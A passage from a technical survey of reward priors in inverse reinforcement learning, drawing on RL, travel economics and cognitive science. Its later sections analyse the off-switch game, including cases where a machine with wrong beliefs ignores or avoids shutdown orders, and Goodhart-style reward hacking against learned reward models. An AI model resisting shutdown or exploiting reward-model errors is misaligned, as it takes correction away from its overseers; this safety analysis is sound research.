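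The algorithm first cycles through the environments until its estimate is reasonably reliable. It then repeatedly collects demonstrations in the environment that would add the most information in directions where it has little. After n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in the worst available environment shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. In experiments, the method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

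Villin and colleagues use no prior beyond a limit on the size of the weights. Their guarantee for environments outside the available set includes an error that more demonstrations can't remove, because some directions in weight space may affect behaviour there but not in any available environment. A Gaussian prior would set the estimate along those directions to its mean, and the uncertainty would be the variance the researcher chose at the start.

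## Are rewards and preferences bell-shaped when measured?

Another way to judge a prior is to compare it with measurements. A histogram of the rewards of all the states in a task would test a prior that treats each state separately. A histogram of one weight, such as dislike of delay, across many people would test a prior on feature weights. Reinforcement learning offers some evidence about rewards within a task, and economics has better evidence about how people differ.

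### Weights and prediction errors in trained Q-networks

*Priors Matter*, by van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, studies agents that receive their own rewards and estimate Q-values with a neural network. Bayesian versions of such agents usually assume a Gaussian prior on the network's weights and a Gaussian likelihood for the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between a Q-value and the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the next step.

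The study starts from a puzzle called the cold posterior effect. Raising the posterior density to the power 1/T, with the temperature T below 1, makes the agent more confident than Bayes' rule justifies. With the right prior and likelihood, T = 1 should do best on average. In four simplified Atari games from MinAtar, however, lower temperatures did better, even in the game on which the team had tuned the agent at T = 1. Possible causes include a bad prior and a bad likelihood.

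To check the prior, van der Vaart and colleagues trained ordinary Q-networks in 18 small benchmark environments and pooled the weights of the second layer. The pooled weights had heavier tails than a normal distribution and were much closer to a Laplace distribution.

Pooling could have produced some of those tails. If the weights were normal within every network, but with a standard deviation of 1 in half the networks and 3 in the other half, the pooled weights would have an excess kurtosis of 1.9. If the variance instead followed an exponential distribution across networks, the pooled weights would have an exact Laplace distribution. So we can't tell from the plot whether the weights are not normal within each task or are normal with a scale that varies between tasks.

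The team then replaced the tuned Gaussian prior with a Laplace prior of the same standard deviation, changing no other settings, and returns at T = 1 rose. A prior fitted to trained weights from environments outside MinAtar raised them further, and almost closed the gap between T = 1 and T = 0 in three of the four games. Changing the prior made little difference at T = 0, where the agent uses only the MAP estimate. That makes sense because at T = 1 the agent explores by acting on random samples from the posterior, so it depends on much more of the distribution than the peak.

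To test the likelihood, the team collected 8,192 temporal-difference errors from a trained agent in each of 19 environments, and repeated this ten times. They rescaled the errors to mean 0 and variance 1 and applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The errors failed the test for normality in every environment. They also failed it for a second distribution, which the main text gives as logistic and the appendix as Laplace.

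With that many errors, a gap of about 0.01 is enough to fail the test. A logistic distribution differs from the matching normal by 0.02, so even that mild a departure would fail. The plots are more informative than the rejections. They show very different shapes in different environments, even after rescaling, so no single likelihood would fit them all.

A more realistic distribution didn't always help. Replacing the Gaussian likelihood with one fitted to each game's actual errors made the agents do worse than they did with the learned prior alone, and in Asterix they learned nothing. The fitted distributions have sharp peaks, which probably make the training objective hard to optimise.

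Van der Vaart and colleagues also object to the central limit argument for normal returns, because their benchmarks are often episodic, many of the rewards are zero, and rewards along a run depend on each other. Of these problems, all discussed earlier, the most serious is that episodes end. They add that the temporal-difference error needn't be normal even if successive Q-values are, because the two Q-values share future rewards. This is correct if each Q-value is only normal on its own, but if they were jointly normal, their difference would be normal however strongly they were correlated.

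None of these studies measured rewards directly. In a deterministic environment, an agent with exact Q-values has temporal-difference errors of zero whatever the rewards are. The weights are also an indirect measure, as explained earlier. The study is good evidence that an unexamined Gaussian prior can hurt performance, but not that rewards follow a Laplace distribution.

### Rewards in benchmark tasks

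Rewards in a benchmark are easy to inspect because someone wrote them down, and many are nothing like a bell curve. In the standard cart-pole task, the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls, so a histogram of its rewards is a single spike. In mountain car, the agent gets a reward of −1 for every step until the car reaches the top.

Deep Sea, an exploration task that van der Vaart and colleagues also used, has a rare large reward. In a version with 20 rows, the agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right each time. Each move right has a reward of -0.0005, and an agent that moves right all 20 times also gets a reward of 1. The agent can reach 210 squares with two actions in each, so there are 420 rewards. All but one are zero or almost zero, and the reward of 1 is about 20 standard deviations above the mean. A reward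 that large is practically impossible under either a Gaussian or a Laplacian with the same mean and variance. Even under the Laplacian, its probability is less than 1 in a trillion.

A prior for tasks like this needs a separate probability that a reward is zero, or at least much heavier tails than a Laplacian's. Bounding the prior would also help, since designers often keep rewards within a fixed range.

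But the histogram depends partly on how the designer wrote the task. Potential shaping can replace the single prize in Deep Sea with 20 penalties of about 1, one for moving left at each square on the winning path. This leaves behaviour unchanged but lowers the excess kurtosis of the rewards from about 415 to about 16. Designers tend to prefer the single prize because it is easier to write and check, but that is no reason to assume in IRL that a person's reward takes the simplest form.

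Benchmark rewards are therefore good evidence for a prior when IRL will be tested on those same benchmarks, but weak evidence about the preferences of drivers or patients.

### How tastes vary between people

Economists who study travel have a closer equivalent of the IRL problem. They model the utility of a trip as a weighted sum of features such as time and cost, and use the Boltzmann formula, which they call the logit model, for the choice between trips. In a mixed logit model, the weights w vary from person to person with some density f, so the probability of a choice is

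P(choice) = ∫ P(choice | w) f(w) dw

The researcher estimates f from the choices of many people, and f is the right prior for inferring the weights of another traveller from the same population.

The usual choice for f is again a normal distribution. Fosgerau and Bierlaire (2006), in *A practical test for the choice of mixing distribution*, call it a default for many applications and propose a way to test it. They multiply the normal density by a flexible correction:

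f(w) = φ(w) × (1 + δ₁L₁(x) + δ₂L₂(x) + …)² / (1 + δ₁² + δ₂² + …)

Here φ is the fitted normal density, x is the fitted normal's cumulative probability at w, and the Ls are standard polynomials on the interval from 0 to 1. If the tastes are normally distributed, every δ is zero. Twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding the δs then follows a known distribution, so a large gain is evidence that the tastes are not normally distributed.

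In simulations with one correction term and a 95% confidence level, the test rejected normality in all 100 datasets with lognormal tastes. It also wrongly rejected normality in 9 of the 100 datasets with normal tastes, compared with the 5 expected at that level.

The real data came from 1,070 Danish bus travellers, who each answered about eight hypothetical questions about faster and cheaper trips. The test rejected, at the 99% level, a normal distribution for the weight on travel time, although the corrected curve looked much like the original. It did not reject the lognormal with one correction term but strongly rejected it with two. The lognormal also fitted much worse than the normal, with a log-likelihood 151 lower.

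Fosgerau and Bierlaire then tried a different model, in which the logarithm of each person's value of time, in kroner per hour, is normal. This raised the log-likelihood by more than 400 over the first normal model. The test statistic was slightly above the 95% threshold for rejection (4.06 against 3.84), but they did not reject the model because the test had been a little too strict in simulations. The new model also treats random errors differently, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the shape of the distribution. The result still supports the earlier point about collisions and stop signs, that a bell curve may suit the logarithm of a trade-off better than the weight itself.

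### Four tastes of Swiss travellers

In *A Comparison of Methods for Representing Random Taste Heterogeneity*, Fosgerau and Hess (2009) compared more distribution shapes on Swiss data. The 389 participants each made about nine choices between public transport routes that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes, and headway (the time between departures). Each model used the same type of distribution for the weights on all four attributes.

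| Distribution of each weight | Parameters in the model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Same value for everyone | 5 | −1,668.0 |
| Normal | 9 | −1,466.7 |
| Triangular | 9 | −1,466.8 |
| Uniform | 9 | −1,467.0 |
| Mixture of two normals | 21 | −1,435.5 |
| Normal with six correction terms | 33 | −1,423.7 |

Letting tastes vary greatly improved the fit. Whether the distribution was normal, triangular or uniform then made little difference, as long as its centre and width were estimated from the data. This supports choosing a Gaussian prior for convenience, but it supports a uniform prior equally well.

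The more flexible shapes fit better than a normal distribution. With one correction term for each weight, twice the gain in log-likelihood is 6.3, below the 95% threshold of 9.5, so the test does not reject normality. With three terms for each weight, it is 46.9, above the threshold of 21.0, so the test does reject it.

The distributions estimated with the flexible models had two peaks for every weight. Fosgerau and Hess doubt that this reflects the real tastes of Swiss travellers, since it seems unlikely that all four tastes would split people into exactly two groups. They suspect that the peaks come from the design of the questionnaire, or from people valuing a change differently depending on whether it is better or worse than what they are used to. So the data are evidence against a normal distribution, but they don't clearly establish what should replace it.

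The error from assuming the wrong shape was easier to see in simulations, where the true distribution was known. When half of the simulated people had a weight of −1 and the other half 1, the fitted normal recovered little more than the centre and range. The flexible models also recovered a normal distribution when it was the true one, so their flexibility did little harm with 1,000 people making eight choices each.

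### Weights with the wrong sign

A normal distribution always gives some probability to both positive and negative values, even for things that nobody wants. In the Swiss data, the fitted normal for the cost coefficient has a mean of −0.448 and a standard deviation of 0.426, which implies that about 15% of travellers would rather pay more for the same trip. The fitted normals for headway and changes imply that about 5% would prefer longer headways and about 4% would prefer more changes.

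The Danish model is far worse. The dislike of travel time has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.34, which implies that about 46% of travellers enjoy longer bus rides. Fosgerau and Bierlaire report an average value of time of about 25 kroner per hour. The mean of the fitted distribution is only 5 kroner per hour, but it rises to about 25 if negative values are counted as zero.

According to Fosgerau and Hess, some researchers have taken results like these as evidence that people enjoy travelling, when the results came from choosing a distribution that extends past zero. Another problem arises when a taste is divided by the cost weight to express it in money. A normally distributed cost weight can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the ratio has no finite mean.

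A doctoral thesis, *Estimation and Interpretation of Discrete Choice Models* (2019), argues for keeping the normal distribution for the cost coefficient, using both real and simulated data. Restricting the coefficient's sign does not by itself guarantee a good fit, as the lognormal's poor result in Denmark shows.

This problem is most extreme for the usual zero-mean prior in IRL, which gives each weight a 50% chance of having the wrong sign. Plenty of relevant demonstrations would correct this, but if a feature rarely varies in the demonstrations, as with collisions, its weight stays close to the prior. Moving the mean away from zero would help more here than replacing the Gaussian with another symmetric distribution.

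### Priors in models of how people infer preferences

Cognitive scientists use almost the same mathematics to describe how people work out what others like. In *A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues give each feature of a toy an independent Gaussian weight with mean zero, and call Gaussian weights "one common variation" of the model.

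In one experiment used to test the model, three- and four-year-olds watched a puppet take five red discs from a box, then guessed which toy the puppet liked. The children offered it a red disc more often when red discs were rare in the box, which suggests they understood that the puppet had picked them deliberately. The model's predictions correlated at 0.93 with the children's choices when the prior variance was 2, and fitted about equally well for any variance above 1.

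The later and fuller account by Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, keeps the normal prior. They chose the model largely because it is simple and widely used. They found that its choice rule worked better than one in which people eliminate options feature by feature, but the main text doesn't compare the normal prior with priors of any other shape. They suggest that giving the prior a nonzero mean would improve some predictions, because certain toys appeal to almost everyone, but they decided against adding another free parameter.

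They also compare two assumptions about how different people's preferences are related. In one model, everybody shares a single set of preferences, while in the other, each person has their own. Both draw preferences from the same normal distribution. The shared model does well with few observations, but the individual model does better once there is enough evidence that people disagree. This could explain why 14-month-olds tend to offer an adult the crackers they like themselves, even after the adult has shown a taste for raw broccoli, while most 18-month-olds offer the broccoli.

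In their work on adults, Jern, Lucas and Kemp call independent Gaussian priors "a standard approach" (*Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*). They deal with the wrong-sign problem by setting the mean two standard deviations above zero for sweets and two below zero for electric shocks. About 2% of the prior then has the wrong sign, compared with 15% for cost in the Swiss estimates.

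*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) reports the same experiment in more detail. Students ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular sweet, or a tolerance for a particular shock. The model's rankings correlated with the students' average rankings at 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. Changing the mean and standard deviation of the prior over a wide range made little difference. The team also tried three choice rules, but every prior they tested against the data was normal.

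To keep the arithmetic simple, they assume in their worked examples that each sweet is worth either 1 or 2, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. This prior puts four of the choices in the same order as the normal prior does. The order seems to depend mainly on which options the person turned down.

That robustness also limits what the experiment can show. Many priors would pass the same test, because a correlation between rankings ignores the size of the differences. Even a perfect fit would show only what people assume about others' preferences, and those assumptions may be wrong. Jern and colleagues cite statistical and marketing papers from the 1990s when they call the normal distribution standard, so their use of it follows the convention and isn't independent support for it.

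### What a direct measurement would need

None of the IRL studies discussed so far measures how reward functions vary across a population for a task on which people use IRL. Doing this for driving would require recording many drivers in comparable situations, estimating each driver's weights on features such as speed and distance from other cars, and examining the distribution of those weights. The travel studies come closest, but they cover only a few features and use hypothetical, single-step choices.

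If researchers could observe a weight exactly, and it followed a Laplace distribution, sixty people would typically be enough to give odds of more than 50 to 1 in favor of the Laplace over a normal with the same variance. Each person would add about 0.07 on average to the log of those odds. Estimation error makes this harder. When the error is normal and has the same variance as the weight, the excess kurtosis of the estimates is only 0.75 instead of 3, and detecting it takes many more people.

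Researchers would also have to keep the histogram from partly reflecting their choice of prior. If they estimate each driver's weights separately under a Gaussian prior, the estimates for drivers with few recordings will be pulled towards the mean. Mixed logit models reduce this problem by estimating the population's distribution together with the individual weights, and the correction terms of Fosgerau and Bierlaire could be added to an IRL model in the same way.

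Differences in reliability are harder to deal with. If β varies from person to person, identical tastes look varied, and normally distributed tastes look heavy-tailed. Ratios of weights avoid this problem because β cancels, which is another reason to measure trade-offs such as minutes per krone.

Testing a prior with a separate reward for every state would need another dataset, since the distribution of one weight across drivers doesn't show how rewards vary across states for one driver. Researchers would also need a convention for fixing the shaping and overall level of the rewards before putting different people's rewards in the same histogram.

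## What does a wrong tail change for a cautious system?

It is still an open question how heavy the tails of real reward functions are, but many uses of IRL don't depend on the answer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that an agent that maximises expected reward, and can't learn any more about that reward, would behave the same if it had only the posterior mean instead of the whole posterior. The prior's shape then affects the agent's behaviour only by changing that mean. The shape can matter more when a system uses its uncertainty to act carefully, by planning for bad cases or asking a person first.

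### Planning for the bad cases

A common way to plan for bad cases is to use the conditional value at risk, the average over the worst part of a distribution, such as the worst 10%. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) applies this to a distribution over reward functions. It seeks policies that balance expected return against the conditional value at risk, with the user setting the weight on caution. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that when the method measures returns against the demonstrator's, the policy imitates the demonstrator except where the posterior leaves little doubt about whether a state is good or bad.

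For a single reward with mean 0 and variance 1, the prior's shape affects these averages as follows:

| Part of the distribution | Gaussian average | Laplacian average |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 20% | −1.40 | −1.36 |
| Worst 10% | −1.75 | −1.85 |
| Worst 1% | −2.67 | −3.47 |
| Worst 0.1% | −3.37 | −5.10 |

Bajgar and colleagues tested risk-averse policies in Q-based variational IRL at the 10% level. At that level, replacing the Gaussian with a Laplacian of the same standard deviation changes the average of the worst rewards by about 5%, while doubling the standard deviation doubles it. The shape matters much more in the far tail, where a reward below −4 is about 55 times more likely under the Laplacian than under the Gaussian.

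Other measures of risk are more sensitive to the tail. The policy-gradient paper also considers entropic risk, which is differentiable everywhere, unlike the conditional value at risk. For a reward r and a degree of caution k, it values a gamble at

−(1/k) ln E[exp(−kr)]

At caution level k, the entropic risk value is −k/2 for the Gaussian and (1/k) ln(1 − k²/2) for the Laplacian. These are −0.50 and −0.69 at k = 1, but −0.70 and −2.79 at k = 1.4, and the Laplacian value is minus infinity for k ≥ √2. Under a Student's t, the value is minus infinity for any positive k. Entropic risk is finite at every level of caution under a Gaussian prior only because the Gaussian has thin tails.

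Demonstrations may do little to correct a wrong tail. Suppose a perfectly optimal expert keeps refusing an action and does nothing instead, for a known reward of 0. However often the expert refuses, this shows only that the action's reward is negative, so the posterior is the negative half of the prior. The expected reward is −0.80 under the Gaussian and −0.71 under the Laplacian, so a system that looks only at averages would rate the action slightly worse under the Gaussian. But a reward below −4 is about 55 times more likely under the Laplacian. A Boltzmann expert's mistakes would reveal more about how bad the action is, but if it is very bad, the data may contain no mistakes.

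### Surprising evidence

The tail also determines how far a system's estimate moves when evidence contradicts its prior. Suppose the system measures a reward directly, with N(0, 1) noise, and gets a reading of −10.

| Prior on the reward | Posterior mean |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 | −5.0 |
| Laplacian, variance 1 | −8.6 |
| Standard Cauchy | −9.8 |

As in the two-action example, the Gaussian's pull towards zero grows with distance, while the Laplacian's stays constant. The Cauchy's pull fades at large distances, so it barely changes the reading.

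Given a reading of −10, the Gaussian model estimates a reward of −5. This is a strange compromise, because it is five standard deviations from the prior mean and also requires a measurement error of five standard deviations. The posterior variance is 0.5 whatever the reading, so the system is as confident in this estimate as it would be after a reading of 0. If the reading was correct, the system has underestimated the penalty by half.

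Heavy tails in the noise have the opposite effect. With a N(0, 1) prior and Cauchy noise, the same reading gives a posterior mean of only −0.2, because a huge measurement error is much more likely than a huge reward. A heavy-tailed prior therefore makes a system respond more to surprising evidence only if the evidence is reliable.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a machine that is considering an action without knowing its value U to a person. The machine has three options:

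- It can act immediately, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the machine off.

The person knows U, and a rational person allows the action exactly when U is positive. Compared with the better of the other two options, the machine's expected gain from deferring is the smaller of

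E[max(U, 0)] and E[max(−U, 0)]

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks that the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate it with Gaussian beliefs about U. The table compares these with Laplacian beliefs, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases:

| Mean of the belief | Gain, Gaussian | Gain, Laplacian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
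| 1 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.000007 | 0.0012 |

When the machine is unsure whether the action is good, the scale matters more than the shape, since doubling the standard deviation at a mean of 0 doubles the gain from asking. The shape matters when the machine is confident. At a mean of 4, the gain is about 170 times larger under the Laplacian than under the Gaussian. Both gains are tiny, but asking usually reduces the reward slightly too. If an interruption reduces it by 0.001, the machine with the Laplacian belief asks first and the one with the Gaussian belief acts without asking.

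People also make mistakes. If the person follows the Boltzmann model and the machine's belief is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the gain becomes

σ² × (the average slope of the person's probability of allowing the action, as U rises) − |μ| × (the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess)

With β, μ and σ all equal to 1, this is −0.13, so the machine acts without asking. A Laplacian belief with the same mean and variance also gives −0.13. Raising σ to 2 changes the Gaussian result to +0.21, so the machine defers.

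*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) calls the normality assumption unrealistic and allows any belief distribution. The machine's decision then depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the person decides correctly in each case. Two beliefs with very different shapes can therefore lead to the same decision. Five numbers are enough if the person's chance of a mistake depends only on whether the action is good or bad. Under Boltzmann rationality, that chance also depends on how good or bad the action is, so more of the belief's shape affects the decision.

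Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a machine is hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is too uncertain. In their simulations, the machine also received a noisy signal of what the person wanted. Widening the machine's belief made it more willing to defer, but it produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the true posterior. Excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the machine had more actions to choose from.

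### When the machine's belief is wrong

The guarantee that deferring never hurts requires the machine's beliefs to be correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when they aren't. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.)

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the machine computes 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty machine values the risky action at 2 or more whatever θ is, so an order to shut down gives it no reason to stop. In 5% of cases the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. This lowers the person's average result by 2.5, which is more than the 2 they get in the best case.

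Hard-coding the machine to obey the shutdown order raises the person's expected result to 0.9. But the faulty machine may then avoid situations in which the button works, if it can.

Carey works through an example with an error in the reward function. He says an erroneous prior would cause the same problem "with trivial modification", but doesn't work through one. The simplest example is a prior that gives θ = 1 zero probability, since no order from the person could then raise that probability above zero.

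A Gaussian gives every value some probability, but its thin tail can make a machine act almost as if bad outcomes were impossible. Suppose a machine's belief about U has mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and the person gives the wrong order with a fixed small probability. When told to stop, the machine must judge whether the action is bad or the person has made a mistake. With a Gaussian belief, it obeys only if the person errs less than about once in 560,000 orders. With a Laplacian belief that has the same mean and standard deviation, the threshold is about once in 3,200. If the Laplacian is correct and the person errs once in 10,000 orders, a machine that assumes a Gaussian will override an order it should have followed. A heavier tail wouldn't be enough to correct for a mean that was badly wrong and a standard deviation that was far too small.

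### Heavy-tailed errors in a learned reward

A system may also optimise a single learned reward and ignore its uncertainty. The tail that matters is then the tail of the error, which is the difference between the learned reward and the true one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to score well on a reward model learned from human judgements. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the trained model close to the original, in the hope that the reward model stays accurate there.

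They prove that this penalty can fail if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the original model. Here "heavy-tailed" means heavier than any exponential, so the Laplacian counts as light. For any such distribution, there is another with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small divergence from it. The construction takes all outcomes above a threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t. This adds at least about c to the mean, while the divergence is roughly

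(c/t) × ln((c/t) / (the original probability of exceeding t))

and shrinks to zero as t grows.

For example, suppose the errors follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. Raising the probability of an error above 1,000 from about one in a billion to one in a thousand increases the mean error by 1.5, with a divergence of only 0.013. If the errors were Gaussian with the same variance, the same divergence could increase the mean error by at most 0.28. A language model could therefore get a very high average score by producing a few answers that are scored far too high, while its true usefulness stayed the same.

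If the errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true utility, however, weakening the penalty makes the expected true utility grow without limit. This can fail when the errors depend on the utility. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true utility is N(0, 1) and the error is Gaussian with variance 4 when the utility is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Selecting for higher and higher scores then brings the expected true utility back to zero, its original average, even though the errors are light-tailed.

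They also measured the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on random text looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's scores on text from a chat model. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for inputs with extreme scores found little to exploit. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02, with a divergence of about 13. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the search covered only a small part of possible inputs.

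### Later results

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reached similar conclusions about measures and goals in general. By their approximate rules, a measure that has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal remains informative among the top one in 50 billion options if the errors are normal. If the errors follow a power law, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can do harm.

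Their main results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When the goal and the error are jointly Gaussian and the goal has the larger variance, pushing up the measure still pushes up the goal, however the goal and the error are correlated. But they also construct a case with power-law errors in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. In that case the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a heavier tail isn't always worse.

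Two papers from October 2026 study the practice of generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out what can be inferred from an extreme score when the true reward is bounded and the error is independent of it. Suppose an answer is equally likely to be right (worth 1) or wrong (worth 0), and the error has variance 1. As the score rises, the probability that the answer is right approaches 1 with Gaussian errors and 0.80 with Laplacian errors. With Student's t errors, it eventually returns to 0.5, the probability before the score is known.

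Gaussian errors are safe here only because their variance is constant. Gui and colleagues prove that if the variance is largest for the worst answers, choosing among enough answers can do worse than picking one at random. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when this kind of failure begins. If right answers have the higher mean score but wrong ones have the larger standard deviation, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

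N = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

If the means differ by 1, this is about 7 answers when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. A wrong assumption about scale can therefore cause the same failure as a wrong assumption about the tail.

Remedies also depend on the tail. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the tail separately for each prompt and selects answers more cautiously when it is heavy. Its scores are bounded, so a heavy tail here means that many answers score close to the maximum. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the Kullback–Leibler penalty with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare answers more severely. They tested it on a reward model whose scores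 they made heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of 6 to 10. Quality, as judged by a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed under the usual penalty, but typically rose and levelled off under the Rényi penalty.

They had to create the heavy tails artificially because common open reward models still look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Gui and colleagues tested real answers across five tasks and a range of reward models, and found that choosing among more answers, up to 32 per prompt, rarely made the results worse. Every failure was in code generation. But 32 answers are too few to reveal a problem confined to the top one in a thousand scores, so a system that chooses among many more could still run into one.

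## Which prior should a study use, and what can it cite?

An independent Gaussian prior is probably good enough for a study that only imitates an expert in the original environment, if the researcher chooses its scale carefully. Another prior is worth the extra work when the researcher knows something an independent Gaussian can't express. The last column of this table covers only the IRL works named above and below.

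| What the researcher believes | Prior that expresses it | Comparison with a Gaussian prior in IRL |
|---|---|---|
| A few states matter and the rest are near zero | Laplacian, or spike-and-slab | None at equal variance |
| Rewards lie in a known range | Uniform or Beta | Uniform only, with mixed results |
| Neighbouring states have related rewards | Ising, or a Gaussian process | Ising did better in one test |
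| Several experts have related goals | Hierarchical or mixture | None that isolates the shape |
| Rewards change rarely over time, or use few features | Few switches, or low rank | One, against a Gaussian random walk |
| Rewards are smooth across states but occasionally large | Warped Gaussian process | None |

### Sparse rewards

The oldest alternative comes from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They choose the reward function that maximizes how much better the expert's actions are than other actions, minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. As The Gradient explains, this penalty encourages solutions with nonzero rewards in only a few states.

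The version in lecture slides from Brown University (2024) makes it easy to see why. It adds up the expert's advantage over every alternative action. This total is linear in the rewards, so each state's reward has a fixed coefficient. The best reward for a state is exactly zero if the coefficient is smaller than λ in absolute value, and goes to the limit Rmax if it is larger. The slides add this limit because the total could otherwise grow without bound. The requirement that the expert's actions be optimal can change some of these values. The solution is sparse, but it gives little information about how much better one goal is than another.

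A Laplacian prior still gives zero probability to a reward of exactly zero. Someone who believes that most rewards are exactly zero can use a spike-and-slab prior, under which each reward is zero with probability 1 − q and otherwise comes from a wide Gaussian. With q = 0.1 and an overall variance of 1, the probability that a reward is more than 4 from zero is about 1 in 49, compared with 1 in 290 under the Laplacian. The spike-and-slab prior is harder to compute with, because a sampler has to choose for each state whether the reward is zero and can't use gradients to make that choice. Replacing the spike with a very narrow Gaussian makes the density smooth.

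The Laplacian density printed in Ramachandran and Amir integrates to 2 instead of 1, which doesn't affect the posterior. But for the same σ, its standard deviation is 2.8 times that of their Gaussian, so a study that swaps one formula for the other changes the prior's scale as well as its shape.

### Bounded rewards

A uniform prior expresses only a range. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses one, and mentions that other priors could add knowledge about the task or the demonstrator. The range is still an assumption about scale, since a uniform prior from −Rmax to Rmax has a standard deviation of 0.58 Rmax. A uniform prior also doesn't pull a MAP estimate away from extreme values. If the expert in the two-action example picks A ten times out of ten, the MAP rewards are at opposite ends of the range, however wide it is.

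A Beta prior can put most of its probability near the two ends of the reward range. With parameters of 0.05 and 0.95, the average reward is 5% of the maximum, so high rewards are rare. This prior suits a planning problem better than the symmetric Beta that Ramachandran and Amir give.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, use a Dirichlet prior, which makes the states' rewards non-negative and sum to 1. They see an advantage in how this separates the reward function from β. Because the total reward is fixed, scaling up all the rewards can't make the expert more decisive. The Dirichlet's parameters control how sparse the rewards are. With 100 states and a parameter of 1 for each, a typical draw spreads the reward over about 50 states, measured by one over the expected sum of squared rewards. With a parameter of 0.01 for each, it spreads the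 reward over about two. The prior doesn't allow negative rewards, so it is awkward for tasks with hazards.

### Several experts or tasks

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf designed their model for demonstrations of several related tasks. Each task has its own reward function, drawn from a common Dirichlet distribution with unknown parameters. A demonstration of one task gives information about those parameters, and so about the other tasks. In a test with 20 random tasks and 50 steps of demonstration in each, the hierarchical model led to better policies than a model that assumed a single reward function for all tasks. The true rewards also came from a hierarchical Dirichlet model, so the result is evidence for sharing information between tasks but not for choosing a Dirichlet distribution.

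They propose a second model, which replaces the prior on β with a prior on how far the expert falls short of optimal, which they find more natural to specify. This model gives more weight to reward functions under which the expert is close to optimal. One weakness is that a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so no other reward function can get more weight from this rule.

Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, use a Dirichlet process to group demonstrations by reward function. After M demonstrations, the next one belongs to a new group with probability

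α / (α + M)

and otherwise joins an existing group with a probability proportional to that group's size. (Here α is a setting that controls how readily new groups form.) New groups get their reward weights from a Gaussian. If α is 1, then after nine demonstrations the prior for the tenth is 10% Gaussian and 90% copies of reward functions already in use. Every component came from a Gaussian, but the resulting prior is mostly a set of spikes.

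One test of the method used 12 recordings of four people playing a Mario game. The method grouped the games by player, except that it put one game by a coin collector with the expert player's games and split another player's three games into two groups. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar mixture to divide one set of demonstrations into smaller groups, each of which a simpler reward function can explain.

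### Related tasks with known rewards

A researcher who already knows the reward functions of similar tasks could fit the prior to them. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of clinicians who write their treatment goals in patients' notes. The paper warns that an informative prior can introduce bias or make the posterior less sensitive to new demonstrations, and it uses the known rewards in the likelihood instead.

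Mandyam and colleagues replace the Boltzmann formula with an average over past records. To estimate how likely an expert with reward function R is to take action a in state s, they give more weight to records that are close to that state and action and that come from experts whose known rewards are close to R. This avoids computing optimal Q-values for every candidate reward function. They report that the posterior concentrates around the true reward with fewer demonstrations than single-task methods need, even when those methods have informative priors. Their method still needs a prior, and they choose a uniform or Gaussian one depending on the application.

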